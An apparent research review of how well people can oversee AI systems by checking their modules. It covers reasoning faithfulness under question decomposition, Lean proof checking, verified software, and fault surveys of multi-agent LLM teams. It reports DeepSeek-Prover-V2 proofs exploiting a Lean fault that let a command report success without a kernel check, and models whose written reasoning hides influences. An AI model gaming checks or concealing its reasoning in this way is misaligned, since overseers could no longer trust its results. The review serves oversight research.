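In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with training in dermatology used a concept model for skin diseases. They adjusted concepts 93 times, but only 14 adjustments changed the model's diagnosis. Their own diagnoses were about as accurate when they made adjustments (78.6 per cent) as when they didn't (78.0 per cent). In a second study, 104 mostly non-expert players used a similar model for blackjack, and adjusting concepts again didn't significantly improve accuracy. Because the two groups did different tasks, the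 studies can't show whether concepts narrow the gap between experts and laypeople.

### Answering sub-questions separately

Language models pass on words instead of scores. An overseer can read those words, but the model may not have reached its answer by the reasoning it wrote down. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether splitting a question into subquestions makes the stated reasoning better match the reasoning that produced the answer. They tested a model related to Claude 1.3, which is now several generations old, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

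One question asks whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The model can reason about it step by step, or it can write sub-questions and answer them all in one conversation. In a third method, a fresh copy of the model answers each sub-question without seeing the original question, and the model then combines the answers.

The researchers planted a mistake in the model's reasoning and counted how often the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model may not be using the reasoning. They also had the user suggest a wrong answer and measured how much accuracy fell. The model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning, so any drop is a sign of an influence that an overseer can't see by reading that reasoning.

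| | Step by step | Sub-questions, one conversation | Sub-questions, separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Points lost to a wrong suggestion | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Writing sub-questions alone made the answer depend more on the written steps, but only answering them in separate copies protected against the suggestion, as Drexler's principle about information predicts. A copy given only "When was the band The Shins formed?" can't be influenced by a suggestion it never received. The protection is incomplete because the final step still includes the original question. Using separate copies also lowered accuracy by about four points.

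The measure also counts a model as ignoring its reasoning when it corrects a planted mistake, so a more capable model could score worse because it corrects more of them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model, and they note that nobody could observe its actual reasoning directly.

If the steps give 1996 for The Shins and 2004 for Paramore, an overseer can look up both dates and see that the answer must be "yes", however the model reached it. But an overseer who reads ten correct concept scores for a knee may not know what grade of arthritis they imply. They can conclude that the scores are right, but not that the grade follows from them or that nothing else influenced it. Checking this would require changing a score to see whether the grade changes as it medically should, or comparing the model with one that uses the true concept values. These tests need labelled data, access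 to the model and enough medical knowledge to recognise a wrong response.

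## Machine-checked interfaces in chips, software and mathematics

Engineers can state exactly what a division circuit must do, and a computer program can then check the design against that statement for every possible input. Nobody can prove that a "find" module finds dogs, because nobody can write down exactly what counts as a dog in a photograph. Where such a check is possible, it needs no judgement, so an overseer can leave the module to the program and read only the specification. Chip designers, programmers and mathematicians have all worked this way, and their work is the best argument available for modular oversight.

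### Proving one module at a time

In assume-guarantee reasoning, a module's specification states what the module assumes about its neighbours and what it guarantees in return. In the medical pipeline, for example, the calculation module assumes that every stroke rate it receives from the extraction module lies between 0 and 1, and guarantees that the difference in risk it passes on lies between −1 and 1.

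1. If every incoming rate lies between 0 and 1, the calculation module keeps its guarantee.
2. Every rate that the extraction module sends lies between 0 and 1.

It follows that the pair never reports an impossible difference, and nobody has had to study the two modules running together.

The second step would have exposed the mix-up between percentages and fractions. A test on the trial with rates of 0.8 and 0.5 would have passed, since both numbers lie between 0 and 1. But a proof has to cover every trial report, including one that prints 12 for 12 per cent, so it fails for a module that copies percentages as printed.

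The guarantee is also weak, since a module that always sent 0.5 would satisfy it. And if the extraction module is a language model, engineers can't realistically prove even this about the model itself. They would have to pass its output through a small ordinary program that rejects any number outside the range, and prove the property of that program.

Reasoning about modules takes more care when each relies on the other. Suppose two controllers each repeat the temperature limit they last received from the other, and both start at 20 degrees. An engineer can prove that each controller will send 20 if the other has only ever sent 20. It follows that both will send 20 forever, because each message depends on an earlier one. If each controller must instead send the same limit as the other at the same instant, both could send 90 and still meet that requirement, so the engineer can no longer conclude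 that they will send 20. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (2010) warns that reasoning with circular rules of this kind can be delicate.

Somebody also has to find the right assumptions. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, tried the method on large verification problems and found that success depended critically on building suitable simplified versions of the modules. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, automated the search for assumptions with a program that starts with a rough assumption and uses counterexamples to refine it.

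Automation made it possible to test whether splitting a proof reduces the computation it needs. Cobleigh and colleagues, in *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008), tried every way of dividing a set of systems in two and compared the results with checking each system whole. Splitting let them verify larger systems in only a few cases, and then only slightly larger ones, even though two modules with 1,000 possible states each can have a million states between them. This is evidence about computation rather than skill, but it means engineers can't assume that dividing a system will make a machine check feasible.

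### Secure parts, insecure whole

A system can lack some properties that all its modules have. Daryl McCullough drew attention to this in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). Non-interference means, roughly, that the public can't learn anything about the secret messages going into a system from what they can see of it.

In a simplified version of a standard example, a machine sends and receives secret messages, and at noon it announces whether the total number it has handled is odd or even. The messages it sends include a random number of dummies. An outsider who doesn't know how many dummies there were learns nothing from the announcement about how many messages the machine received.

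Suppose two such machines, A and B, are connected so that each sends its dummies to the other, and a user sends secret messages to A. If the user sends 3 messages and the machines exchange 4, then A has handled 7 and B has handled 4, so A announces "odd" and B announces "even". Each message between the machines adds one to both totals, so the announcements differ exactly when the user has sent an odd number of messages. Anyone who compares them can therefore tell whether that number is odd or even, which neither machine reveals on its own.

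Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference does carry over when there is no feedback, that is, when nothing flows from B back to A. In the example, B would then have to send its dummies somewhere else, and their unknown number would hide the user's messages again. Zakinthinos and Lee also found a way to join systems that preserves non-interference when there is feedback.

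An engineer can find a violation of "the limit never exceeds 20" by looking at a single run of the system. Secrecy is more difficult because it depends on which other runs would have looked the same to an outsider, and connecting two modules changes that set. Whether AI modules are passing each other hidden information, as they can through the scores in concept models, is the same kind of question, so an overseer may not be able to answer it from separate proofs about each module.

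### Chips

Chip manufacture probably offers the best example of an interface that replaced skill. In the 1970s, designing a chip generally required knowledge of a particular factory's process. Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of Xerox reduced what a designer had to know to a short list of geometric rules, such as the minimum width of a wire and the minimum gap between two wires. They expressed the rules as multiples of one length, λ (lambda), so a factory that learned to make finer circuits could change λ and keep the rules. A program could check a layout against the rules.

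Students who knew little about manufacturing could now design chips that worked. In 1979 more than a hundred designers, mostly at universities, sent in layouts for one shared production run. The rules narrowed the gap between these novices and the industry's specialists, as the claim about skill requires. But the rules ensured only that the factory could make the shapes on the layout, so a circuit that added two numbers wrongly could still satisfy all of them.

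Intel's Pentium processor had a design flaw that sometimes made it divide wrongly. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician, discovered this in 1994 while doing calculations on prime numbers. Five entries were missing from a table that the division circuit used. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, for instance, gave about 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions would give a wrong answer, so a billion random tests would have had only about a 10 per cent chance of finding the flaw. Replacing the chips cost Intel hundreds of millions of dollars.

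Division is well suited to proof because almost anyone can understand the specification, which is that the circuit must return the true quotient, correctly rounded. After 1994, Intel and its competitor AMD employed specialists to prove their arithmetic circuits correct. By 2009, Intel's engineers were reporting that proofs had replaced much of the testing for the part of the Core i7 processor that does calculations.

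Whole chips have no such simple specification. In the 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, 14 per cent of projects had a chip that worked at first manufacture, down from 24 per cent two years earlier. The most common reason for remaking a chip was an error in what the circuit does, rather than a manufacturing fault. Chips are getting more complicated and most projects still rely heavily on simulation, so the survey doesn't show that proofs are failing. But an industry with strict interfaces and decades of experience still doesn't reliably get the whole chip right the first time. Even a complete proof about arithmetic doesn't cover behaviour that a processor's specification leaves out, such as how long an operation takes.

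### Where errors remained in verified software

Compilers, which translate programs into processor instructions, allow a fair comparison between software that has been proved correct and software written with ordinary care. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random test programs. Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code when given valid programs.

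One of these compilers was CompCert, most of which has a machine-checked proof that the translated program does what the original says. The mistakes that Csmith found in it were outside the part covered by the proof. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), CompCert's middle stage had none of the bugs found in that stage of all the other compilers. By early 2011, its developers had a version that Csmith had tested for about six years of processor time without finding a program it translated incorrectly. This is impressive for software, and people who use CompCert can benefit from it without understanding how the compiler works.

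In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) describe 16 bugs they found by reading and testing the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that coordinate several computers. Some of the bugs could crash a server or make it return wrong results.

The location of the bugs matters more than their number. In a passage that Faria (2017) posted to a system safety mailing list, Fonseca and colleagues report that the bugs were where verified parts met other things. They found them in the specification, the tools that run the proofs, and the "shim", a thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system. The team spent more than eight months looking for errors in the verified protocols and found none.

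The MIT lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* explain how a system can fail even when its proof is valid. For example, a verified program relies on an unverified operating system to send its messages, and may assume more than the operating system guarantees. The specification can also omit a necessary requirement. Suppose a customer asks a bank's server to pay out £50, the confirmation gets lost, and the customer's computer sends the request again. If the specification doesn't require the server to act on each request at most once, a server that pays out £100 can still be proved correct.

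These studies support modularity more strongly than most of the experiments with people do, because detection was nearly perfect inside the proved parts. They also suggest where an overseer should look, since most of the remaining errors were in interfaces and specifications. MIT's notes suggest testing the specification and feeding the interfaces random input. But finding the 16 bugs took researchers who could read both the proofs and the code, and the study gives no evidence that a less skilled overseer would have found them.

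### What the reader of a Lean proof has to trust

Mathematics should suit machine checking even better, because it has no operating system or factory to connect to. Lean is a language in which people and AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs. Its core, called the kernel, is a fairly small program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from earlier steps and a few permitted axioms. The kernel should reject a proof if any step fails, even if the proof is millions of lines long and its author was careless or dishonest. A reader therefore needs to trust the kernel and understand the statement of the theorem, including the definitions it uses, but doesn't need to read the proof.

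The usual method for computing a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, needs about *N* log *N* operations for *N* samples. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that about *N* times the square root of log *N* operations are enough, and that no method can do substantially better. This would be a considerable saving for someone overseeing an AI system that does mathematics.

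The proof fills a 41-page paper and relies on a theory that OpenAI developed in another one, but Maier found the formal statement short and readable. In it, a gate forms a weighted sum of two earlier values, the complexity of a table of numbers is the smallest number of gates that computes it exactly, and the Fourier table has its usual algebraic definition. Someone with a few years of university mathematics can check that this is the intended question. They can also see what the theorem leaves out, such as the time a real computer spends moving data, which is why Maier expects the theorem to change very little in practice.

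Within a day of the release, a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt the proof on a single Apple machine, which took about four hours. Ikesan found no unfinished steps and no extra axioms, and confirmed that the theorems matched the published statements. To test the comparison itself, the blogger changed the exponent in a statement from 1/2 to 1/3, and the comparison rejected it. These checks required knowing how to use Lean but not how to judge the argument. No specialist had published a review of the mathematics at that point.

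The December 2026 disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture shows how easily readers can overestimate what a machine check covers. The conjecture said that any four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without kinks. OpenAI's model wrote six papers about exotic spheres, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. As GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains, the theorem checked in Lean is that the conjecture is false, which takes just one exotic sphere. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many, but the Lean theorem doesn't cover that claim.

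Lean didn't check the argument in the lead paper either. That paper uses a tool called Khovanov homology to tell the spheres apart, whereas the Lean proof counts mathematical objects called monopoles. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted by the lead paper because it follows a programme Morrison had helped develop. But the lead paper's argument had no Lean proof yet, so Morrison joked that it might be nonsense and invited readers to have their own AI systems work on one.

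Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, make the same point more severely about another OpenAI result, on whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. They argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so it can't show that the written proof is correct. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. If they are right about the mismatch, readers should not rely on the written argument. The theorem is unaffected as long as its formal statement is correct, and a mathematician can still read one particular statement carefully despite the general result.

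The kernel can also be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a bug that undermined the kernel's soundness. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a different fault in older versions of Lean, where a command could report success without the usual kernel check. At least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI system trained to write Lean, relied on this fault. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect systems trained for reward to find and use any such loophole.

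A second kernel written by other people reduces this risk because it tends to miss different errors, and the extra check takes only computer time. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that its auditors ran OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication through two kernels written in different programming languages, and both accepted it.

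### Statements that do not say what was meant

No kernel can check whether a statement means what its author intended. Xena gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3. This version looks right but is false in Lean, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement.

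Three recent audits suggest how common such mistakes are. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, wrote Lean versions of the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal. They worked by hand for ten months, reviewed each other's statements, and then had AI models look for errors. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), from Google DeepMind and several universities, describes a large public collection of statements and an audit of 100 of them. Xena looked at the Lean files for 290 theorems that OpenAI released in October 2026.

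| Source | Statements | Did not match the intended theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Browning and colleagues | 50 | 11 (22%) |
| *Formal Conjectures* | 100 | At least 14 |
| Xena | 290 | About 38 (13%) |

Unlike the other two rows, the last row counts about 38 cases in which the Lean file proves another result from the paper and never states the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the accompanying Lean theorem is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but a reader who sees only that a paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily assume that the proof covers the main theorem.

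The harm from a wrong statement depends on which way it is wrong. If it claims too much, like the version of Fermat's theorem, it is usually false, so no proof will pass. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 flawed statements that two AI provers had failed to prove. After correction, one prover proved three of them and the other proved two. Mistakes like these waste effort, but they don't lead anyone to believe something false.

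A statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous, because a valid proof of it looks like a success. One problem in CombiBench required that a word have no period shorter than *N*, but did not exclude 0, which is trivially a period of every word. No word can meet that requirement, so any conclusion followed from it. Of the 14 unfaithful statements in the *Formal Conjectures* audit, only three were weaker than intended. Four were unprovable, and the other seven were slightly different problems that were at least as hard. On those figures, a proof could give false reassurance for about 3 per cent of statements, although the audit may have missed some.

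People sometimes treat a proof as evidence that the formal statement is correct. For example, the company Axiom recently proved a famous theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, in Lean. According to Xena, the strongest evidence that the formal statement is correct is that Axiom's program proved it. A proof is good evidence that a statement doesn't claim too much, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't claim too little, because statements that claim less are easier to prove.

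### How much skill it takes to read a statement

The Fourier statement is probably among the easier ones to read. By contrast, Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib, Lean's standard library, whose definitions human experts have checked. For the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena reports that nobody was known to have claimed a careful check of all the important ones. The overseer no longer has to read the proof, but reading the statement can still be a lot of work.

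The statement about exotic spheres is short because it uses Mathlib's definitions. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that its auditors read this statement and compared it with the standard conjecture. They had not yet examined the definitions inside the proof, which came in a release of almost 328,000 lines. They don't strictly need to for the main theorem, because if one of those definitions were wrong, the proof would not reach a conclusion that uses only Mathlib's terms.

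Even so, reading the short statement takes training. The assumptions that Go Check Yourself lists don't include compactness, which roughly means that the space is finite in extent. They don't need to, because a four-dimensional space that resembles the sphere in the way the statement requires must be compact. But it takes a course in algebraic topology to know this, and a careful beginner might suspect a gap.

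Readers also need to know Lean's conventions. Lean defines 2 ÷ 0 as 0, and 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers, so a formula that looks familiar may not have its usual meaning. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) points out that people who haven't learned Lean can't easily judge whether a formal statement is correct.

Browning and colleagues' results suggest that even skilled reviewers don't always catch errors. Their team combined mathematicians from several fields with experienced Lean users, and 11 of their 50 statements still contained mistakes after the team's own review. The AI models also found that seven of the journal's theorems were false as printed, mostly because the papers left out a trivial condition. One theorem puts an upper limit on a positive number, and the limit includes the logarithm of a certain size. When that size is 1, the logarithm is 0 and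 the theorem fails. Specialists know to ignore this case, so none had needed to write it down.

AI models may therefore become better than people at reading formal statements. Browning and colleagues used Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and nobody has found another error since the team made its corrections. Older models were much less useful. In a test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 caught 91 per cent of known mismatches, but only 24 per cent of its warnings were right. Their other figures imply that it wrongly flagged about half of the sound items. Someone skilled enough to read the statements had to sort through these warnings.

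Once someone has carefully checked a formal statement, many later readers can rely on that check. *Formal Conjectures* publishes statements of open problems in advance, so whoever finds a proof can't adjust the statement to fit it. When an AI model helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in 2026, people could test it against a statement already in the collection. OpenAI's proof about fluids also used a statement from the collection. An overseer who trusts the earlier check needs little mathematics but may still need a powerful computer. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind Xena, could check it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

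None of these audits compared experts with laypeople, so they don't measure how much machine checking narrows the gap between the two. They do show that when a machine checks an argument, overseers no longer have to judge it themselves, but they still need the skill to judge whether it addresses the right question.

### Games for untrained players

The US defence research agency DARPA tried to get untrained people to help with software proofs. Its Crowd Sourced Formal Verification programme turned parts of the work into free online games and released the first five in December 2013. Proof programs often cannot finish a proof because they lack an assumption about what one part of a program can rely on another to provide, and DARPA hoped players would supply the missing assumptions.

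In Flow Jam, players adjusted the widths of connected pipes. Each pipe stood for a piece of data in a real program, and its width showed whether the data might have some dangerous property. A wide pipe feeding into a narrow one was a conflict. If a player removed every conflict in a level, the widths translated into annotations that a checking program could use to prove that a certain kind of flaw was absent.

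A later game, Binary Fission, showed players particles that each represented a snapshot of a program's variables. A particle's colour showed whether the program then worked or failed. Players separated the colours with a series of filters, and each filter was a simple logical test, such as "*x* is greater than 0". Together, the filters formed a condition under which that part of the program would work. According to the game's developers, players who knew nothing about verification found conditions that were concise, general and sometimes new.

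DARPA reported that players of the first games had produced hundreds of thousands of annotations, and that some had contributed to proofs that particular flaws were absent from real programs. Since a program checked whatever the players produced, a bad answer could waste time but could not make a false proof pass. This is a good use of unskilled people, arguably a better one than asking them to judge whether a step in an argument is sound. But the players were supplying material for proofs rather than overseeing anything. Experts had chosen which flaws to look for, and a player adjusting pipes could not tell if they had chosen the wrong ones.

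## What fault surveys show about interfaces

Researchers found bugs in verified software mostly at its interfaces and in its specifications, because proofs had removed the errors elsewhere. Most software has no such proofs, and the calculation about checking a system piece by piece used an assumed figure of 30 per cent for the share of errors that are interface errors. Researchers have classified faults in real systems since the 1970s, and their counts can replace that assumption.

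### Counts from conventional software

Basili and Perricone (1982), in *Software Errors and Complexity*, studied a satellite-planning program of about 90,000 lines, mostly written in Fortran. For 33 months, from coding to maintenance, programmers filled in a form for each change they made, and a supervisor checked it. The researchers sorted the errors into five kinds, of which interface errors were the most common, at 39 per cent.

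They defined an interface error as one involving something that a module uses but that lies outside it, such as an incorrect call to another module. This definition covers more than the errors that appear only when someone compares two modules' assumptions. For example, an inspector who has the calling module and a good description of the module it calls can sometimes see that a call is wrong.

In the same project, programmers fixed 89 per cent of errors by changing just one module, which Basili and Perricone call a good argument for modularity. The argument is weaker for overseers, who have to notice errors, than for programmers, who have to fix them. In the medical pipeline, changing either the extraction module or the calculation module would fix the mix-up between percentages and fractions, but an overseer would have to look at both to notice it.

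Basili and Perricone also traced 48 per cent of the errors to requirements or specifications that were wrong or that someone had misread. An overseer who compares a module with its specification can catch a misreading, but will pass a module that correctly follows a wrong specification. In a more typical system from the same organisation, most errors were in the design of a single component. The researchers attribute this to developers who knew that kind of problem well and requirements that changed less. If so, the mix of errors depends on how new the task is as well as on how engineers divide the system.

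Later surveys of large real-time systems found higher proportions of interface faults. Perry and Evangelist (1987), in *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults*, analysed one such system. Perry and Stieg (1992), in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, report that 68 per cent of the faults in that analysis were interface faults. They used the same broad definition in their own survey of design and coding faults, in an AT&T system of at least a million lines of code, and found 49 per cent.

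Perry and Stieg asked the developer who had closed each fault report to choose one of 22 fault types, and then counted 16 of the types as interface faults. Some of their classifications are debatable. If faults in error handling, resource allocation and data structures count as local instead, the share of interface faults falls from 49 to about 41 per cent. Developers returned about two-thirds of the questionnaires, some of them describing repairs made nine months earlier, and management did not allow the researchers to check the answers.

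The developers found interface faults about as easy to locate as other faults, though slower to fix. This mildly encouraging result suggests that interface faults aren't especially hard to find for people who know the system and can run all of it, but an overseer who sees one module at a time has neither advantage.

The developers who had fixed the faults blamed 18 per cent of them on a lack of knowledge, which the questionnaire described as needing to know something but not knowing "that I needed to know it". Their most common suggestion for preventing faults (24.5 per cent) was to walk through how the application's processes and data interact. That would give developers a better understanding of the whole application, which modular oversight is supposed to make unnecessary. Only 7 per cent of answers recommended formal interface specifications, though about three-quarters of those concerned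 interface faults.

### The stage at which people look

A survey can only count the faults that someone recorded. Perry and Stieg's records began with testing. By then, three to fifteen colleagues had reviewed each design and three to five had reviewed the code, but nobody recorded what the reviewers caught.

This could change the shares a lot. Suppose a system starts with 70 local faults and 30 interface faults, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the local faults but only 30 per cent of the interface faults. That leaves 14 local faults and 21 interface faults, so a survey of the testing stage would find that 60 per cent were interface faults, twice the original share. In this example, an overseer who reads the modules as they are first written should expect the 30 per cent share, while one who starts after programs have tested every module separately should expect something like 60 per cent.

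*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993), which Colyer summarised in 2017, also covers errors found at a late stage. Lutz examined 87 errors in Voyager's software and 122 in Galileo's, all with potentially significant or catastrophic effects. Engineers had found them during integration and system testing, when they put the parts together and tested the whole. Lutz traced such errors mainly to requirements documents that did not match what the spacecraft needed, and to misunderstandings about how the software connects with the rest of the system. Colyer points out that the process arguably worked, since the engineers caught these problems before using the software.

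### Cloud systems that each worked as designed

Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, used a much stricter definition, counting a failure only if every system involved had behaved correctly according to its own specification. They read 55 public incident reports, 20 each from Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and 15 from Amazon's, and judged that 11 (20 per cent) described such failures. The reports often left out technical details, so some of these judgements are uncertain. Cloud companies also tend to publish only their worst incidents.

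One of their open-source examples involves Spark, a program for analysing data, and HDFS, the Hadoop file system. HDFS gave compressed files a size of −1, but Spark rejected negative file sizes, so its jobs failed whenever they read a compressed file. Either convention would have worked if both programs had followed it.

To study such failures in detail, the team randomly sampled 360 serious, resolved issues from seven open-source systems. Two people labelled each issue independently, and a senior colleague helped settle disagreements. They found 120 such failures. In an older dataset, they found 39 among 105 issues, and the paper's introduction cites this 37 per cent as evidence that the failures are common. But all 360 issues named at least two systems, and the 105 already carried a label for possible cross-system problems. Neither figure is a share of all faults, so the calculation can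 use only the 20 per cent figure.

Of the 120 failures, 89 showed up as crashes or similar breakdowns. Tang and colleagues conclude that running the systems together in a test would expose most of them, with no special method for deciding whether the output is right. Developers rarely run such tests. Only 6 per cent of Spark's integration tests included another system that Spark depends on. When the researchers built a tool to test Spark together with Hive, which stores data in tables, it found 15 new discrepancies. An unskilled overseer could use a tool like this if someone else had built it.

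Errors that don't cause a crash are harder to catch, so people may report them less often. When modules exchange numbers or plain English, one can easily misinterpret another's output without crashing. For example, the pipeline that gave a patient the figure "one in three" made this kind of error, yet its answer was readable.

Dividing a system more finely may also make its interfaces harder to check. Xu and Sun (2024) argue in *Cross-System Interaction Failures* that newer cloud designs make each subsystem smaller and simpler while the interactions become more complex and varied. People have long disagreed about whether this leads to more faults overall.

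### Whether small modules have more faults

Basili and Perricone expected large modules to have more errors per line than small ones, but found the reverse. The third and fourth columns of figures in the table give errors per 1,000 executable lines.

| Executable lines in module | Modules | Modules with an error | Error rate, all modules | Error rate, only modules with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
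| Up to 50 | 258 | 49 | 16.0 | 65.0 |
| 51–100 | 70 | 25 | 12.6 | 33.3 |
| 101–150 | 26 | 13 | 12.4 | 24.6 |
| 151–200 | 13 | 7 | 7.6 | 13.4 |
| Over 200 | 3 | 2 | 6.4 | 9.7 |

They thought the most likely reason was that interface errors are spread evenly over modules, whatever their length. If each module has 0.2 interface errors on average, plus 5 other errors per 1,000 lines, a 50-line module has 0.45 errors, or 9 per 1,000 lines, and a 200-line module has 1.2 errors, or 6 per 1,000 lines. A 10,000-line program would have 90 errors if it consisted of 200 of the smaller modules, and 60 if it consisted of 50 of the larger ones. In *Module Size & Defect Density*, Malaiya (2000) proposes a model of this type, in which some faults come from the assumptions built into modules and the parameters passed between them.

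If this is right, an overseer gets modules that are easier to read, but the system has more errors, and a larger share of them are at interfaces. Basili and Perricone offered other explanations, including that programmers took more care over large modules or that large modules still contained undiscovered errors.

Critics objected that dividing faults by module size can by itself make fault density fall as modules get longer. Suppose every module has one recorded fault on average, regardless of length. Modules of 50 lines then have 20 faults per 1,000 lines, and modules of 200 lines have 5. Shape of Code's *Impact of function size on number of reported faults* (2020) explains that a graph of fault density falls steeply in this case, even though the number of faults doesn't depend on module length. Malaiya lists Rosenberg among the researchers who considered the correlation misleading.

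Leaving out modules without faults makes this worse. A 20-line module with one fault has 50 faults per 1,000 lines, while a 500-line module with one fault has only 2. In the table, the smallest modules have 2.5 times the error rate of the largest when all modules are counted, and 6.7 times when only modules with errors are counted. Shape of Code points out that one later study, which claimed to confirm Basili and Perricone's result, left out modules without reported defects.

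The objection doesn't refute the original finding, because Basili and Perricone's main figures include every module. If errors occurred at a constant rate per line, dividing by size would have given roughly equal rates. But the rate for the largest modules is based on three modules, and a comparison of existing modules can't show what would happen if someone split one of them, because programmers may put different kinds of code into short modules. Later studies also disagree. Malaiya lists one that finds the lowest fault density at around 200 lines and another that finds no significant relationship with size.

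An overseer who can inspect only a few modules may care more about how likely a module is to contain an error than about its errors per line. About 19 per cent of the smallest modules contained an error, compared with half of those with 101 to 150 lines. Small modules can therefore have the most errors per line and still be the least likely to contain any.

### Failures in teams of language-model agents

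The most widely used fault survey of AI systems comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues at Berkeley, who classified failures in teams of language-model agents in 2025. Agent Communications Vault's *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* summarises an early version, in which six experts studied more than 200 records of work by seven agent systems. The experts developed their categories from the records, without a fixed list at the start, and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups.

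- Specification failures, later renamed system-design failures, include an agent that ignores explicit instructions.
- Coordination failures include an agent that goes ahead with an ambiguous request instead of asking, or that disregards another agent's feedback.
- Verification failures include stopping before the task is finished, and approving a wrong result.

The annotators' agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If two annotators would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agree 94 per cent of the time. People can evidently apply the labels consistently, but that doesn't prove that a labelled failure caused the bad result. Models' low scores when asked to find the decisive step in agents' logs suggest that judging the cause is harder.

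In the early version, 42 per cent of failures were about specification, 37 per cent about coordination and 21 per cent about verification. A later version covers 1,642 records, labelled by a language model, and gives 44, 32 and 24 per cent. The change could come from the larger sample or the new labeller, so it isn't evidence that agents had become better at coordinating.

These groups don't correspond exactly to local, interface and system-level errors. Ignoring instructions, which accounts for 11.8 per cent of failures in the later version, is in the specification group, but it is a local error that someone with the instructions and the output can see. An agent that approves a wrong result, the type behind 9.1 per cent of failures, has failed as an overseer, and the original mistake may have been of any kind.

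Computers can catch some interface errors between agents. *MASLab* (2025) looked at failures of AgentVerse, a system that first asks a model to list, in a fixed format, the agents it needs. With a small open model, format errors caused about a fifth of the failures on one set of hard science questions, 53 per cent on a general exam and 57 per cent on maths problems. The researchers chose this case because it was an outlier, and current models are surely better at following a format. A program can detect a badly formatted list without any judgement, but it would miss a well-formatted list of the wrong agents.

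Papers from 2026 don't settle whether the shares have moved with newer agents:

- *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) presents a breakdown for its own agents, but the figures are identical to those in Cemri and colleagues' later version, so they can't count as a second survey.
- *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) relies on the same 1,642 records.
- *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the taxonomy to three cases in which teams of agents estimated probabilities. In one, agents who criticised each other's views abandoned a correct minority opinion. In another, the later stages of a pipeline gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence. The third, in which agents converged on a midpoint, did not fit any single category well.
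- *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) builds a more detailed taxonomy of communication failures, but only from discussions that ended in a wrong answer. It therefore can't show how often the same signs appear in successful discussions, which an overseer would need to know to estimate false alarms. It also lets one discussion have several labels, because causes often interact.

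### The calculation with measured shares

The original calculation assumed that 30 per cent of errors were interface errors, and found that an overseer who checked single modules would catch 63 errors in every 100. The table uses the measured shares instead and also treats all other errors as local.

| Source of the share | Interface errors | Errors found per 100, one checker per module | Errors found per 100, three independent checkers |
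|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, cloud incidents | 20% | 72 | 78 |
| Cemri and colleagues, coordination failures | 32% | 61 | 66 |
| Basili and Perricone | 39% | 55 | 59 |
| Perry and Stieg | 49% | 46 | 50 |
| Perry and Evangelist | 68% | 29 | 31 |

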